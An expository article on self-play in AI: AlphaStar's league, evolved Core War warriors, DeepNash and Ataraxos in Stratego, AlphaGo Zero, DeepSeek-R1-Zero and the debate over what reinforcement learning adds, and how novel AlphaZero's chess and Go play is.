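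The final main agents reached Grandmaster, the game's top rank, with all three races and placed above 99.8% of human players. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave the exploiters specific goals, which made them much better at finding weaknesses.

### Whether the league is evolution

Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius (2019), in *AlphaStar*, argue that the system is an evolutionary algorithm, for three reasons.

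The first is population-based training, which trains many networks at once and replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger. For example, two networks might learn by gradient descent with step sizes of 0.001 and 0.002. If the second does better, its weights replace those of the first, which also gets a slightly altered version of the second's step size, say 0.0024, and both continue learning. Arulkumaran and colleagues call this Lamarckian evolution because the copy inherits what its parent learned. It meets all of Lewontin's conditions for whole networks, because the networks differ, copies resemble their parents, and better networks leave more copies.

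Their other two reasons are competitive coevolution, because the players train against one another, and quality diversity. Quality diversity is a family of evolutionary methods that search for many good solutions of different kinds. They point out that AlphaStar's players had different goals, such as beating a particular rival or building more of a certain unit, and that the final agent was a mixture of complementary players.

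They were describing the January 2019 version, and DeepMind's announcement of it, *AlphaStar* (2019), largely supports them. It describes new competitors branching from existing ones, settings that could be adapted during training, and a final agent drawn from the league's Nash equilibrium. It describes the method as taking the ideas of population-based training further, but doesn't mention winners overwriting losers.

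The final paper fits their description less well. Vinyals and colleagues mention population-based training only in connection with another system, which learned to play Capture the Flag in the shooting game *Quake III Arena*. In their own league, no learner copies the weights of a more successful one. Main agents keep their weights throughout, and an exploiter that restarts goes back to the imitation network. The program that played people online was a single main agent for each race, so the final mixture was dropped too.

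The players in the final league still coevolve, and much of the diversity remains because the exploiters were included to find different strategies. But selection in the league only determines who plays whom. A player that beats the main agents gets more games against them, which influences what they learn, but it leaves no more descendants than a player that loses. By Lewontin's test, the later and stronger AlphaStar was less of an evolutionary system than it would have been with population-based training.

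AlphaZero has even less in common with evolution. It has no second lineage, no exploiters, and no fixed copies of old versions to play against. Its store of the last million games includes some positions from earlier versions, but those versions can't exploit a new mistake because they no longer play. If the network loses its ability to counter an old strategy, only its own search and random exploration can reveal the problem.

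### Evolving programs against their ancestors

Digital Red Queen keeps a history of opponents and also evolves the players. It uses Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. For instance, a warrior can write an illegal instruction at the location its opponent will execute next. The last warrior running wins.

Kumar and colleagues start with one warrior and evolve a second to beat it, then a third to beat both, and so on.

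1. Pick a warrior from an archive.
2. Ask a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to change its code in a way that might improve it.
3. Run the new warrior against the champions of all earlier rounds.
4. Sort the warrior by how many processes it starts and how much memory it uses. Keep it if it beats the best warrior so far in that category.
5. Repeat, then make the best warrior the new champion.

Each round meets Lewontin's conditions for evolution. Warriors vary, a changed copy resembles its parent, and only warriors that do well stay in the archive to be copied. The variation isn't blind, because the language model was trained on human writing and its changes are aimed at improvement. But it makes them without seeing the results of any battles, so much still depends on selection. Sorting warriors into categories also matters, since each round produced weaker champions when the researchers kept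 only the best warrior.

The first experiment had no arms race. It evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Of these human-written warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But a typical evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% of them, so most had specialised in beating one opponent.

They then ran the full arms race 96 times, each starting from a different human-written warrior, and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors not used in training. Champions from later rounds beat or tied with more of them. The number of rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77% when each new warrior had to face up to ten previous champions instead of one.

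Champions from separate runs also became more alike in which opponents they beat and by how much, while their code stayed just as varied. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, such as insects and mammals evolving eyes independently. The effect is weak and appears only as a statistical trend over many runs. At the rate they measured, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The runs also shared one language model and one way of scoring, which may have made the champions more alike, although the shared model should have made their code more similar too.

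Some convergence within a run is expected, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the growing set of opponents, so the task changes less from round to round. Convergence between runs is more interesting because it suggests that an arms race can lead to similar behaviour from different starting points, even when the programs producing it differ.

### Games with hidden information

Chess players see the whole board, so every position has a best move that works even if the opponent expects it. In a game with hidden information, a predictable player reveals what they are hiding. A poker player who always bluffs will lose to anyone who notices, and one who never bluffs will get no calls on a good hand. Good play requires the right mixture of bluffing and betting on good hands, and a learner that keeps adjusting to its opponent can circle around that mixture without reaching it.

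A policy that learns rock-paper-scissors against itself under the replicator equation can fail to reach equilibrium. The equation keeps the product of the policy's three probabilities constant. If the policy starts with 0.5 for rock and 0.25 each for paper and scissors, the product is 0.031. The product at equilibrium is 0.037, so the policy can never reach equilibrium from that start.

Stratego is a much harder case. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's identity stays hidden until it fights. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put the number of nodes in its game tree at about 10⁵³⁵, which is 10¹⁷⁵ times as many as in Go. Their program, DeepNash, learned through self-play with a method based on the replicator equation, but changed the payoffs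 so that learning would settle down. In a simplified form, the learner treats the payoff of an action as

$$u'(a)=u(a)-\eta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

- $u(a)$ is the action's real payoff.
- $\pi(a)$ is its current probability.
- $\rho(a)$ is its probability under a fixed reference policy.
- $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment.

An action becomes less attractive if the learner uses it more than the reference policy does, and more attractive if the learner uses it less. This turns the circle into an inward spiral. The learner then settles at a compromise between the equilibrium and the reference policy, so DeepNash makes that compromise the new reference and starts again. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes the same loop of changing the game, solving it, and updating the change.

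Suppose that rock's win over scissors counts double. The equilibrium is then 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. If the reference is an equal mixture and $\eta$ is 1, learning settles at about 37% rock, 39% paper and 24% scissors. When that policy becomes the new reference, learning settles at about 35%, 46% and 19%. Scissors is now further below its equilibrium share, but the policy as a whole is closer to the equilibrium, and it spirals in over later rounds.

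The all-time top-three ranking that DeepMind (2022) reported for DeepNash on Gravon, an online Stratego site, overstates the system's strength. According to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), most serious players had left Gravon by then. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

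Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos, which also learned from scratch through self-play. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer could study its play between games, but Ataraxos couldn't adapt to his. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 and took about 160 million games, compared with an estimated $3 million or more and 5.5 billion games for DeepNash.

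Ataraxos restrains cycling differently. Its reference policy for moves is to pick a piece at random, then a random legal move for it. This policy stays the same throughout training, but the strength of the pull towards it changes. Early on, the pull is strong and the learner takes large steps. Both then shrink together, because large steps with a weak pull would let the policy swing from one extreme to another. When the researchers weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then became predictable, often easy to exploit, and less able to learn. When they weakened it too slowly, its play remained underdeveloped.

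The replicator equation therefore isn't essential to learning such games. Ataraxos uses standard policy optimisation with this damping added. In a 2026 comparison described in MIT News' *Game theory generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, general-purpose policy gradients sometimes did better than methods built on game theory in games with hidden information, although researchers had long assumed that the game-theoretic methods would be clearly better.

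Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos also searches before each move. A second network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. The program plays out candidate moves on boards filled in with those guesses, using its own policy for both sides, and then makes one more damped update to its policy for that decision alone. Search raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218. But when the researchers removed the penalty for departing from the trained policy, the rating fell to 1,733, far below its level without search, because the search had found moves that worked against the program's own policy but failed against other opponents.

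## Starting from human games or from nothing

AlphaStar's networks began by imitating people, while AlphaZero and Ataraxos started from nothing. That choice determines how much a program inherits from people.

Human games contain knowledge that players have tested. A network that copies professional Go players can learn, from records alone, openings that took centuries to work out. But it also copies the players' habits and mistakes, and the records contain little about moves that people rarely try. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaZero project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, see the same problem in copying human thought. They imagine a program trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem by spirits in nature. One trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago might have used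 Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by testing their ideas against the world.

Self-play can go beyond what people have tried, but it needs a simulator fast enough for millions of games and a reliable way to tell who won. The rules of Go are enough to build both. Even random play produces a winner, so a network with random weights gets useful feedback from its first games. Few problems outside games have these advantages. For example, a program that designs drugs can't test millions of them overnight, because real trials take time.

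### The same network trained both ways

The cleanest comparison comes from the AlphaGo Zero experiments. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on games from KGS, an online Go server, to predict the move the human player chose in each position. AlphaGo Zero's own network learned instead to predict the share of the search that each move received. For the second network, they also gave the error in the value prediction a hundredth of its usual weight, to stop the network from fitting the results of particular games too closely. They then tested both networks on a separate collection of professional games.

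| Network | Training | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, 20 blocks | 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 20 blocks | 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, 40 blocks | 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The blocks are groups of layers, so the last network is about twice as deep. In the last column, 0 is perfect, and a network that gave both sides an even chance in every game would get 0.25. These figures contradict the claim in the article's text that the human-trained network predicted winners better. The text and the figures agree that it predicted moves better.

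The human-trained player was also stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. After 36 hours the self-taught player passed AlphaGo Lee, which had taken several months to train, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. The larger version later beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Neither match was against the human-trained player, so these scores are weaker evidence about the value of human games than the 24-hour result.

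A network can predict human moves less well and still play better because prediction accuracy measures agreement with people, including their mistakes. Suppose a professional finds the best move in 80 positions out of 100. A perfect player would agree with the professional at most 80 times. A network that had also learned which mistakes professionals make could agree more often but would play worse. The perfect player's agreement drops further when two moves are equally good and professionals prefer one of them by convention.

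Search probably widens the gap in strength, because it examines many positions that follow from odd or bad moves. Strong players avoid those positions, so their games contain few examples of how to evaluate them. Self-play reaches such positions constantly, especially early in training.

Even so, the self-taught network's first choice matched the professional's move in about half of all positions, although it had not trained on any human games. A random legal move would usually match about 1% of the time or less. Much of what professionals know must therefore follow from the game itself. The larger self-taught network played better and also matched professionals' moves slightly more often.

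### Human games first, then self-play

The earlier versions of AlphaGo combined both sources.

| Program | How it learned | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Policy from human games, then self-play; value from the policy's games against itself | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Similar, but with larger networks and a value learned from the whole program's self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Human games first, then AlphaGo Zero's method, with some hand-written features | 4,858 |
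| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Self-play only | 5,185 |

The rise in ratings as the human contribution shrank doesn't show that human games limited the programs. AlphaGo Master gained about 1,100 points over AlphaGo Lee while still starting from human games, but it had the new network design, which was worth about 1,200 points in Silver and colleagues' separate comparison. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over Master is a better test of the effect of starting from human games. But Master also used hand-written features and fast simulated games, which Zero did not, so we can't attribute the whole difference to human games.

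Mathematics has no opponent to play against, but a computer can check every step of a proof written in the formal language Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a program inspired by AlphaZero that learned to prove theorems in Lean. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the system also automatically translated 80 million statements into formal language to try to prove during training. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

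AlphaProof's training isn't strictly self-play, because it has no opponent. Without an improving opponent, it depends on its supply of mathematical statements to prove for problems of the right difficulty.

### What "zero" means in language models

A large language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word of human text. This is imitation learning on a huge scale. Many developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes its successful attempts more likely.

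The Chinese company DeepSeek named one such model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. "Zero" means that DeepSeek skipped the usual step of training the model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, though people still contributed in other ways. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded correct final answers in the requested format. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

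- The base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of web pages and e-books, with a good deal of mathematics and code. Some of the pages contained answers from OpenAI's models.
- The questions included 26,000 from mathematics exams and competitions, with reference answers.
- The prompt told the model to reason before answering.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers show the influence of its base model's training text. It sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer, probably because most of that text was in those two languages. Rewards for correct answers could not have taught it either language. *DeepSeek-R1* also credits pretraining with the ability to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning can select the good ones.

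*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed the human questions too. One model both sets and solves small programming tasks. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing, and Python checks the answer. The model gets no reward for setting a task that it always or never solves. Otherwise, its reward is 1 minus the share of successful attempts, so setting a task it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875. This is close to self-play, because the task-setter's success depends on a solver that is also improving.

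But the model had already learned from human text, and the result depended heavily on that start. The method raised the average score by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 points for one with 7 billion and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. Zhao and colleagues also compared two versions of the 7-billion-weight model. The one specialised in code began 3.6 points behind the other in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead.

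Language models need to start from human text because a random network would almost never earn a reward. If a model chooses from 100,000 tokens and the answer requires ten particular ones in order, random guessing succeeds on average once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. AlphaZero can start from random weights because a chess position has only about thirty legal moves and enough of its games end in a win.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

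If pretraining supplies plausible solutions, reinforcement learning might only make the good ones more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.

An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters.

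| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average, one attempt | Average, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks almost three times as good with one attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest solvable questions in another test, and for 24 of those questions they found at least one solution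 with correct reasoning. The base models could already produce the kinds of solutions that the trained models used. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, however, did extend what it could solve.

A month earlier, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) had concluded that such gains were "not merely reranking" of what the base model could do. Yue and colleagues tested models released by that project and concluded the opposite.

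*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) later traced the loss of abilities to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. If the right approach appears in 1% of attempts, a batch of 16 attempts will miss it 85% of the time, and training can settle on a common wrong approach before the right one turns up.

Training also produces gains that the totals can hide. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but other problems stopped being solvable and increasingly offset this gain. So a falling total doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new. But failing 256 times doesn't prove that a problem was out of reach, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving it on each attempt would fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

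*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so small improvements at each step compound. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem it would almost certainly have failed on all of 256 attempts before.

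Reinforcement learning can't improve a model on a problem it never solves. DeepSeek used GRPO, which makes above-average answers more likely, so if all 16 answers to a question are equally wrong, it reinforces none of them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a suitable order can get around this and take a model beyond its base model's abilities. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the outcome of reinforcement learning depends on how close a task is to what the base model can already do.

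In the models Yue and colleagues tested, much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from selecting among solutions that pretraining had supplied. This is often taken to show a fixed limit on reinforcement learning, but the evidence doesn't support that broader claim. AlphaZero's search can also overlook a good move. Exploration noise and a short list of legal moves make this less likely, but neither is enough when the task is to write a long argument.

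### Pretraining with no human data

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) also removed the human text. They started two networks from random weights. The generator writes short computer programs, and the learner predicts the programs' output one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at a time.

1. The generator writes new programs. The system adds slightly altered copies of earlier programs that earned high rewards, along with some old programs unchanged.
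2. A simple simulated computer runs them all.
3. The learner takes a gradient step towards predicting the outputs, and the generator takes one towards writing programs that earn more.

The difficulty is in choosing the reward, because there is no game to win. Rewarding output that is hard to predict would fail, since the generator could produce random bytes, which remain unpredictable however much the learner improves. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward a program for extending what the learner has recently been able to learn:

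$$r=\big|\langle \mathbf{g},\,\mathbf{P}\odot\Delta\theta\rangle\big|$$

- $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the learner's error on the program's output.
- $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the learner's weights over the second half of training so far.
- $\mathbf{P}$ rescales each weight's change, using the learner's own step sizes.
- The brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

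Suppose the learner has two weights, and only the first has changed recently, by 0.3. Ignoring $\mathbf{P}$, a program whose gradient is 2 for the first weight and 0 for the second scores 0.6, while a program with those gradients swapped scores 0. A program that the learner already predicts well has a gradient near zero, so its score is also low.

Part of this system meets Lewontin's conditions for evolution: the programs vary, altered copies resemble their parents, and the programs with high rewards get copied. The generator and the learner, however, change by gradient descent.

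By round 512, the generator had written programs that output the Fibonacci numbers and the powers of 3. Among 164 million programs drawn at random, the researchers found none that produced either kind of sequence. They then tested the learner on web text, images, speech, music, DNA and code without training it on any of them. Its error fell steadily as they spent more computation on self-play, roughly following

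$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-b}$$

where $L$ is the error, $C$ is the computation, $E$ is the level below which the error won't fall, and $b$ measures how quickly it approaches that level. The researchers compared their values of $b$ with published ones for networks trained directly on each kind of data.

| Data | $b$ with self-play | $b$ with direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048 to 0.099 |
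| Images | 0.145 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C source code | 0.116 | 0.17 |

For web text, ten times the computation removes about 25% of the self-taught network's error above $E$, compared with 10 to 20% for direct training. The self-taught network is still worse at predicting text, because its $E$ is higher. It can learn general patterns such as repetition and nesting, but it can't learn facts about the world, such as the capital of France, without data from the world.

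The learner could also learn simple tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples in its input. When the researchers then trained it on natural data, it needed 28% less data for images and 35% less for sound than a network that started with random weights. That comparison leaves out the computation used for self-play, and the gap in error had mostly closed by the end of training.

The experiment was also small, using networks with fewer than 25 million weights that could read only 4,096 bytes at a time. Natural data had some indirect influence, because the researchers chose the training settings by measuring errors on web text and DNA. Training on sentences from human-designed artificial grammars worked better than self-play on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech. Cowsik and colleagues present the method as a way to study what can be learned without natural data, and they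 don't expect it to replace such data.

### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton argue that AI must now learn mainly from its own experience. They believe developers have nearly used up the best human data, and that such data can't contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered. Human ratings also limit a program, because it can't learn a better strategy from raters who fail to recognise it. They would rather base rewards on consequences. For example, someone could bake a cake and report how it tastes, instead of judging the recipe by reading it.

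In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton use AlphaZero as a model for learning from experience instead of human data, but they concede that programs like it never moved from simulation to real problems. A game has one precisely defined reward, whereas real problems have many ill-defined ones. Silver and Sutton propose combining measurements such as heart rate or exam results into rewards based on what a user wants. They also acknowledge that moving away from human data may make systems harder to interpret.

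Silver and Sutton's evidence that the change has begun comes largely from AlphaProof and DeepSeek's work, and both started from human material. Yue and colleagues, writing in the same month, raise a problem for the DeepSeek example. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out solutions that the base model could already produce, a high score after training is weak evidence that the model has discovered anything for itself. As a remedy, they suggest scaling up the training and letting models interact with an environment over many steps. This is close to what Silver and Sutton recommend, so the disagreement is mainly about what existing systems have achieved.

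## How new the resulting play is

Silver and Sutton argue that systems should learn from experience, and they assume that copying people keeps a system from finding anything new. A program's play can be new in at least three ways. It can include a move people hadn't considered. It can rely on a concept people lack, so that they don't understand the move even after seeing it. It can also change how people play afterwards. One of these can happen without the others, since a new move may rest on an old idea, and players may copy a move without knowing why it works.

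### Move 37

The best-known new move in Go came from AlphaGo, a program that had trained on human games. On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, it placed a black stone on the fifth line, in empty space. IT Brew (2025) recounts that the announcers and many of the Go players in the room thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a person would play there at about 1 in 10,000. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, still treats this creative move as a sign that AI was ready for scientific problems.

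The figure of 1 in 10,000 came from what AlphaGo had learned about human play. The search used that probability as a prior, which affects how soon it examines a move but doesn't determine the move's value. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have had a very high value to overcome such a low prior. Part of that value came from AlphaGo's value network, which had learned from self-play, and part came from fast simulated games that AlphaGo played to the end.

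AlphaZero's search formula gives a rough estimate of how much searching this takes. Suppose a conventional move has a prior of 0.5 and a value of 0.1, while an odd-looking move has a value of 0.2. If the odd move's prior is 0.05, the search first tries it after 16 simulations. If its prior is 0.0001, the search first tries it after about 110,000 simulations, and needs about 110,000 more before it has examined the odd move more often than the conventional one. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second in its matches, so even this would take only a few seconds.

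The human games made the move harder to find, but search and self-play made up for that. In evolutionary terms, variation was biased against the winning move, but selection had enough trials to reach it anyway.

Fan Hui, the European champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2015, gives a different explanation. On Google Arts & Culture, he describes its decisions as "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play". That fits AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, but not the program that beat Lee. David Silver's remark in the documentary *AlphaGo* that the program "went beyond its human guide" is more accurate. Since that program learned from human games, Move 37 can't show that a program has to learn without them to play something new. It can't show that the games helped either, because nobody has reported what the same program would have played without them.

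### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

An unusual move doesn't show whether the program understands the game in an unusual way. For *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers at DeepMind and Google worked with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik to look inside the network. They tested whether simple formulas, called probes, could detect human concepts in the network's internal numbers, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen.

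Each of the network's 20 main layers produces 16,384 numbers for a position. The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept, at each layer and at many stages of training, and penalised probes that used many of the numbers. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish's evaluation formula, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves. They tested the probes on positions that weren't used to train them. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

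Many of the probes worked, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game, but others failed, especially those for concepts about pawns. The probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position scored above 0.75 by the tenth layer once the network had trained for 64,000 of its million steps.

The concepts appeared in a recognisable order. The network learned the importance of material mostly between training steps 10,000 and 30,000. King safety, threats and mobility began to affect its value estimates from about step 32,000, and standard openings spread between steps 25,000 and 60,000. By step 128,000, its relative piece values were close to those in chess books.

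Before he had seen any of these measurements, Kramnik looked at samples of games between versions and described much the same progression. The version from step 16,000 lost material in bad exchanges. The version from step 32,000 understood material but underestimated attacks on its king.

AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, while people's became more varied over the centuries. The researchers measured this variety in bits. A player who chooses each of the 20 legal first moves equally often has 4.32 bits of variety, and one who always plays the same move has none. AlphaZero started at 4.32 and ended between 2.76 and 3.02 in three training runs. In recorded human games from before 1800, the figure was 0.33, because nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn two squares. It had risen to 1.87 by the end of the twentieth century.

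This contrast is less striking than it looks. A network with random weights starts with nearly the maximum variety, so that variety could only fall. The early human figure comes from only 135 games, and AlphaZero's final figures include the effect of the random choices in its training games.

Players long considered the Berlin Defence, one of Black's replies in the Ruy Lopez, slightly worse than the usual pawn move, before Kramnik made it respectable at the top level. Two of four AlphaZero networks that started from different random weights came to prefer the Berlin, with probabilities of 89% and 93%, and the other two came to prefer the pawn move, with 86% and 89%. The researchers weren't surprised, because there is no major difference between the two replies in opening theory.

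### Players rewarded for being different

If separate runs produce some variety by accident, a reward for variety might take AlphaZero further from human play. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a team of ten AlphaZero players in one network, which received the player's number along with the position. One player was rewarded only for results. The other nine were also rewarded for placing their pieces, on average, on different squares from their most similar teammate.

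The size of this extra reward depends on the factor

$$1-\left(\frac{d}{\ell}\right)^3$$

where $d$ is the player's distance from that teammate and $\ell$ is the distance the researchers wanted. At half that distance the factor is 0.875, and at the full distance it is zero. Beyond that it becomes negative and pulls the players back together, so they can't collect ever more reward by playing strangely.

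The players developed different habits. One castled later than the others, and another often placed its king's bishop on the long diagonal. They also did best in different openings, and the team was 50 Elo points stronger than ordinary AlphaZero when the researchers picked a suitable player for each opening.

Even so, in the eight popular openings that the researchers displayed, where people choose different moves, the ten players chose only moves that grandmasters also play, though some are rare. More search also reduced the variety: across 3,233 openings, the team of players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position with 400 simulations and 1.65 with 100,000. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that this could reflect the narrowing top of the spinning-top shape, where strong players have less room for different styles. Or the variety may have been tuned to 400 simulations, the number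 used in training.

People also had ideas that AlphaZero lacked. The researchers collected 53 puzzles that mislead chess programs, many of them draws that programs evaluate as wins for one side. Humans can solve most puzzles of this kind. A quickly trained AlphaZero solved about 4%. After training on self-play games that started from the puzzle positions, without being shown the solutions, it solved 96%. The learning method could discover these ideas, but its ordinary games had almost never reached positions that required them.

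### Why AlphaZero and people overlap

The overlap may come from chess itself, as in convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies because water slows them in the same way. Likewise, a queen controls more squares than a knight whoever is playing, so any learner that wins games will come to value the queen more. Champions from separate runs of Digital Red Queen also grew slightly more alike in behaviour.

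The other explanation is that researchers found human concepts because they tested only for those. A probe for king safety can't discover a concept that has no name. It may also be detecting something that merely tends to accompany king safety in the test positions, which all came from human games. When the researchers broke down the network's numbers without using human labels, they could interpret some patterns in the early layers, such as the squares a bishop could reach, but not most of the patterns in the later layers.

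The overlap is too consistent to come only from the method. The researchers trained the same kind of probe at every stage, so a rise in its score must come from a change in the network. A second training run gave very similar results. The Berlin Defence also fits the convergence account. The runs produced similar values for the pieces, where there is a clear answer, but different preferences between two replies that are about equally good.

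But the second explanation does limit the conclusion. The probes show that AlphaZero has many human concepts. We can't use them to work out what share of its concepts are human, because nobody knows how many others it has.

### Concepts that people lack

Researchers have to start from AlphaZero's choices to find a concept that humans haven't named. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues did this in four steps in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

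1. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.
2. They compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines that it rejected, and looked for the simplest pattern in the network's internal numbers that separated them. If the first of three numbers is 5 on the preferred line and 1 on the others, while the remaining two are always the same, the pattern needs only the first.
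3. They tried to teach each pattern to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves, using example positions, and tested it on new ones. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and checked which set could better reconstruct the pattern. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games consistently did better, which removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

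The last step measures how new a pattern is, but only by comparing it with a sample of human games as AlphaZero's own network represents them. An idea could pass this test even if a grandmaster had already thought of it.

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved 12 or 16 puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then solved the same number of new puzzles on the same concepts.

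| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the grandmasters gave 13 correct answers out of 52 before studying the analysis and 24 out of 52 afterwards. That is encouraging, but no comparison group solved both sets without studying the analysis, and the second set may have been easier. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. In some cases, a grandmaster mentioned that move in the written comments and then chose another.

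The puzzles show more clearly what was new. In one, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero instead moved it two squares further, to tempt Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which in one line made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces and continue developing. Provoking a pawn in this way is an old idea. Schut and colleagues suggest that the planned queen sacrifice may be new, and say that the concepts in general often combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual rules.

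AlphaZero's new concepts therefore seem to be largely new judgements about when familiar ideas apply. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players learn rules such as "bring your king to safety" early and then look for moves that fit them, while AlphaZero learned for itself what matters. Some concepts were hard to teach. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn advance before any teaching, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle on the same concept because the move left Black a pawn ahead.

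### What people did afterwards

Go offers much more data on whether people's play changed. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They measured each move's quality with KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned through self-play. If KataGo's preferred move gives a 55% chance of winning and the professional's move gives 52%, the professional's move scores 97 out of 100.

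A game's novelty score is 60, the last move considered, minus the number of the move at which the game first departed from every earlier game in the records. A game that does so at move 10 scores 50. Scores normally fall over time because the records keep growing and new games follow old ones for longer.

Both measures rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and other superhuman programs followed, although quality had barely changed in the previous 66 years. The new moves also got better. Before 2016, the first new move in a game scored on average about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points.

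Players could have got these results simply by memorising a program's moves, and Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways.

- They excluded the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the rest still rose.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game is unlike any before it. Quality rose there too.
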